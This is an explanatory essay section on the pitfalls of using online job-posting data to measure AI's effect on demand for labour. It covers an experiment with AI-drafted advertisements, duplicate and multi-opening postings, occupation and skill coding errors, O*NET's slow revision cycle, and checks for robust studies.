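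### An experiment with AI-written advertisements

AI can itself increase the number of postings. Wiles and Horton (2025, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*) tested this in a randomised experiment on a website where employers hire remote workers. An earlier version of the paper (Wiles and Horton, 2024, *More, but Worse*) describes the design. For six weeks in the summer of 2023, the site offered some new employers an AI-written first draft of their advertisement and left others to write their own. The 181,962 employers in the sample posted 50,125 jobs.

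About 75% of employers offered the AI writing tool accepted it. They described the job in a sentence or two, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the rest. Employers with access to the tool spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of people hired didn't rise. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that the AI-written posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire. This almost exactly offset the increase in posting, since 1.19 × 0.85 is 1.01.

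Wiles and Horton give two reasons. Some of the extra advertisements came from employers who were less committed to hiring and mainly wanted to see who would apply. The AI drafts were also vaguer. A request for a programmer with four years of experience in particular languages might become one for an experienced person with a software background. Advertisements in the group offered AI were more alike, and job seekers could no longer take a long, detailed advertisement as a sign that the employer was serious.

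Because the site chose at random who was offered the tool, this is strong evidence that AI can raise postings without raising hiring. The 19% increase doesn't carry over to ordinary companies, though. Only a quarter of new employers on the site finished the first advertisement they began, so there was plenty of room for an increase. Employers who had posted before finished 92% of theirs, so a tool that got every draft published would raise their postings by at most 9%.

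If AI has inflated postings for office jobs more than for manual ones, studies of exposed occupations underestimate how far demand has fallen. Such uneven inflation seems plausible, since people who recruit for office jobs probably use AI more, but the experiment covered only remote work, so it can't test this.

The vaguer wording matters more for studies of job content. If AI drops the list of programming languages from an advertisement, a researcher will record lower skill requirements for a job that hasn't changed. This could account for some of the 7% fall in requested skills that Zakerinia and colleagues found in jobs prone to automation. Comparing only employers whose advertisements show no sign of AI writing would help to separate changes in wording from changes in the jobs.

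### Duplicates and shared advertisements

Employers copy advertisements from site to site, and the copies are hard to remove completely. Hireology's *February 2026 Hiring Insights* (2026) cites Lightcast data showing 6.93 million total postings that month, of which 3.51 million were unique.

Meisenbacher and colleagues describe a 2019 University of Virginia study that compared Burning Glass with the National Labor Exchange in one region. Burning Glass had 24% more postings, but 29% of them were duplicates, compared with 6% at the exchange. Without duplicates, Burning Glass had fewer postings, about 88 for every 94 at the exchange. Meisenbacher and colleagues build free tools for the exchange's data, so they have a stake in the comparison, and Burning Glass, now part of Lightcast, may have improved since then. The duplicates seem to have been spread evenly across areas, because the two databases'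 counts by area had a correlation of 0.996.

Duplicate postings are harder to remove for remote jobs, because an employer may advertise one job in dozens of states, and a check that compares title, company and location will count each state's version separately. If a company advertises a remote job in 20 states and later decides to fill it at headquarters, the count falls from 20 to one, even though the company still wants to hire one person. Remote work is common in the occupations most exposed to AI, so the retreat from it after the pandemic would exaggerate the decline in demand for those occupations. Researchers can test for this by leaving out remote postings or by counting each employer's job titles once nationally.

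Advertisements that cover several openings cause the opposite error. An engineering firm that recruits all its graduates through one posting could cut its intake from 20 to five without changing the number of postings. Firms are more likely to advertise jobs for experienced engineers individually, which could help explain why junior and senior postings fell together while payroll records show a shift away from young workers.

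### Mistakes in reading the text

Software also has to work out which occupation each advertisement is for. Workshift reports a test of four public programs that assign occupations from job titles alone, using 65,645 titles from employers' public filings. The programs chose the right detailed occupation code between 30% and 49% of the time. Developers of one of the programs helped write the article. Lightcast uses its own rules, which may do better, but evidence reviewed by Meisenbacher and colleagues put the accuracy of Burning Glass's occupation, education and experience fields below 80%.

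Many of these mistakes do little harm. Coding a petroleum engineer as a mining engineer, for example, barely changes the job's measured exposure to AI. As with wrong seniority labels, random mistakes that move jobs between exposed and unexposed groups can hide an effect on skilled jobs but are unlikely to create one.

Missing information is less predictable. In the Virginia review, 36% of Burning Glass postings didn't name the employer, so any study that follows firms has to exclude them. Only about half of postings stated the education or experience required.

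Skills are even harder to extract. Meisenbacher and colleagues estimate that 86% of the skill statements their tool reports are correct, but that it finds only 58% of those in the text. That estimate is based mainly on assessments from three language models. If the tool missed the same share of skills each year, the misses would cancel out in comparisons over time, but a change in how postings are written could alter that share.

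A typical advertisement has about 1,000 words, of which fewer than 200 concern skills, according to an analysis that Workshift cites. Much of the rest can be standard text. If a company with 5,000 advertisements adds a sentence about using AI responsibly to its template, a keyword search could count all 5,000 as new AI jobs. O'Kane warns that employers may also add AI skills because they are fashionable. Researchers can delete passages that recur across an employer's advertisements, and some count a posting as an AI job only if it mentions a specific technique.

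Employers also leave out skills they take for granted. An employer that requires an accounting licence has little need to mention arithmetic. If using AI becomes as ordinary as using email, employers may stop mentioning it even as its use spreads. This omission probably distorts counts for skilled jobs most, because a degree or licence stands in for a long list of abilities. Surveys that ask workers what they do at work are the best check.

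### Changes that need no advertisement

A company with 100 engineers that replaces ten a year will describe at most a tenth of its engineering jobs in that year's postings. AI could take over half the report writing done by the other 90 engineers without changing any of those postings. Because posting studies cover only the jobs being filled, they can miss large changes in skilled work where people stay for years.

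Counts of job postings leave out layoffs. If a company dismisses 20 engineers and then advertises for five, its postings go up by five. Official surveys and the notices that US employers must file before mass layoffs can fill part of this gap.

Job postings miss many internal moves, so they can overstate the harm automation does to workers. Suppose an insurer automates claims processing and retrains 15 clerks as sales agents. It stops posting clerk jobs, but it never advertises the sales jobs the clerks now fill. Such retraining may be common. Liberty Street Economics reports that significantly more firms in the New York Fed's region say they are retraining workers in exposed occupations than say they are hiring fewer of them.

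Postings are poor evidence on pay as well. Only 7% of the Burning Glass postings in the Virginia review gave a salary, and Liu and Webber left wages out of their study because the information was so weak. If AI let less qualified people do an engineer's work, pay could fall while the number of postings stayed the same. Payroll records are the obvious way to check. In the ADP payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted how many young people they employed rather than their base pay.

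### The slow renewal of O*NET

Most exposure scores depend on O*NET's task lists, which its staff revise in rotation. In 2009, O*NET was collecting survey data on about 200 occupations a year, enough to cover some 900 profiles in four and a half years, which is why it is often described as having a five-year cycle. But the pace has varied. Release 29.0 revised only 101 occupations, about half as many as this year's main release, according to O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance*, and at that rate revising every profile would take nine years. Meisenbacher and colleagues found some occupations with data last collected in 2006. O*NET does refresh parts of every profile each year, and job titles and software more often.

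Because O*NET surveys occupations in rotation, a gradual change can look sudden. If the importance of bookkeeping in accountants' work fell by 0.2 rating points a year, and O*NET surveyed accountants only in 2018 and 2023, the database would show no change for five years and then a drop of 1.0, just after ChatGPT's release. A researcher could easily mistake that drop for an effect of AI.

Small changes in O*NET ratings may be sampling error. O*NET has an average of 71 responses per occupation. If the answers on its five-point importance scale have a standard deviation of 1, each average has a standard error of 1/√71, or about 0.12. The difference between two independent surveys then has a margin of error of roughly 0.33. A shift of 0.2 in one occupation is within that margin, though averages across many occupations are more precise.

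A fixed task list hides intensive change completely. A financial analyst who used to build spreadsheets and now checks AI's forecasts is still listed with the same tasks and exposure score until the next survey. That score may be too high or too low, because the job may be losing exposed work or gaining it. Scoring the text of postings partly fixes this, but has the problems already described. In June 2026, the US Labor Department asked for ideas on modernising O*NET, according to NCDA, an association of career advisers.

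### Checks for any study of postings

Four checks catch most of the serious errors:

- The data should start well before the event, as the New York series does, so that any pre-trend is visible. Because the mix of jobs online also changes over a long period, the result should hold among firms or websites that are present throughout.
- The result should survive a change of exposure score, since raters disagree. One score based on what AI could do and one based on how people use it make a better pair than two of the same type.
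- The comparison should allow for industry, for remote work and for changes in demand that cut across industries, such as the end of the boom in hiring programmers.
- Payroll or official records should show the same change. In Texas, Dodini and Smith report that state records point to effects on the employment and earnings of recent graduates, which is more convincing than the fall in postings alone.

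Payroll data have gaps too. About 30% of the ADP records have no job title, and the sample includes few firms with under ten employees. But these gaps are mostly unrelated to the problems with postings, such as duplicate advertisements and employers who don't intend to hire, so a decline that appears in both sources is probably real. It doesn't show that AI was responsible, because higher interest rates would also reduce both postings and payrolls.
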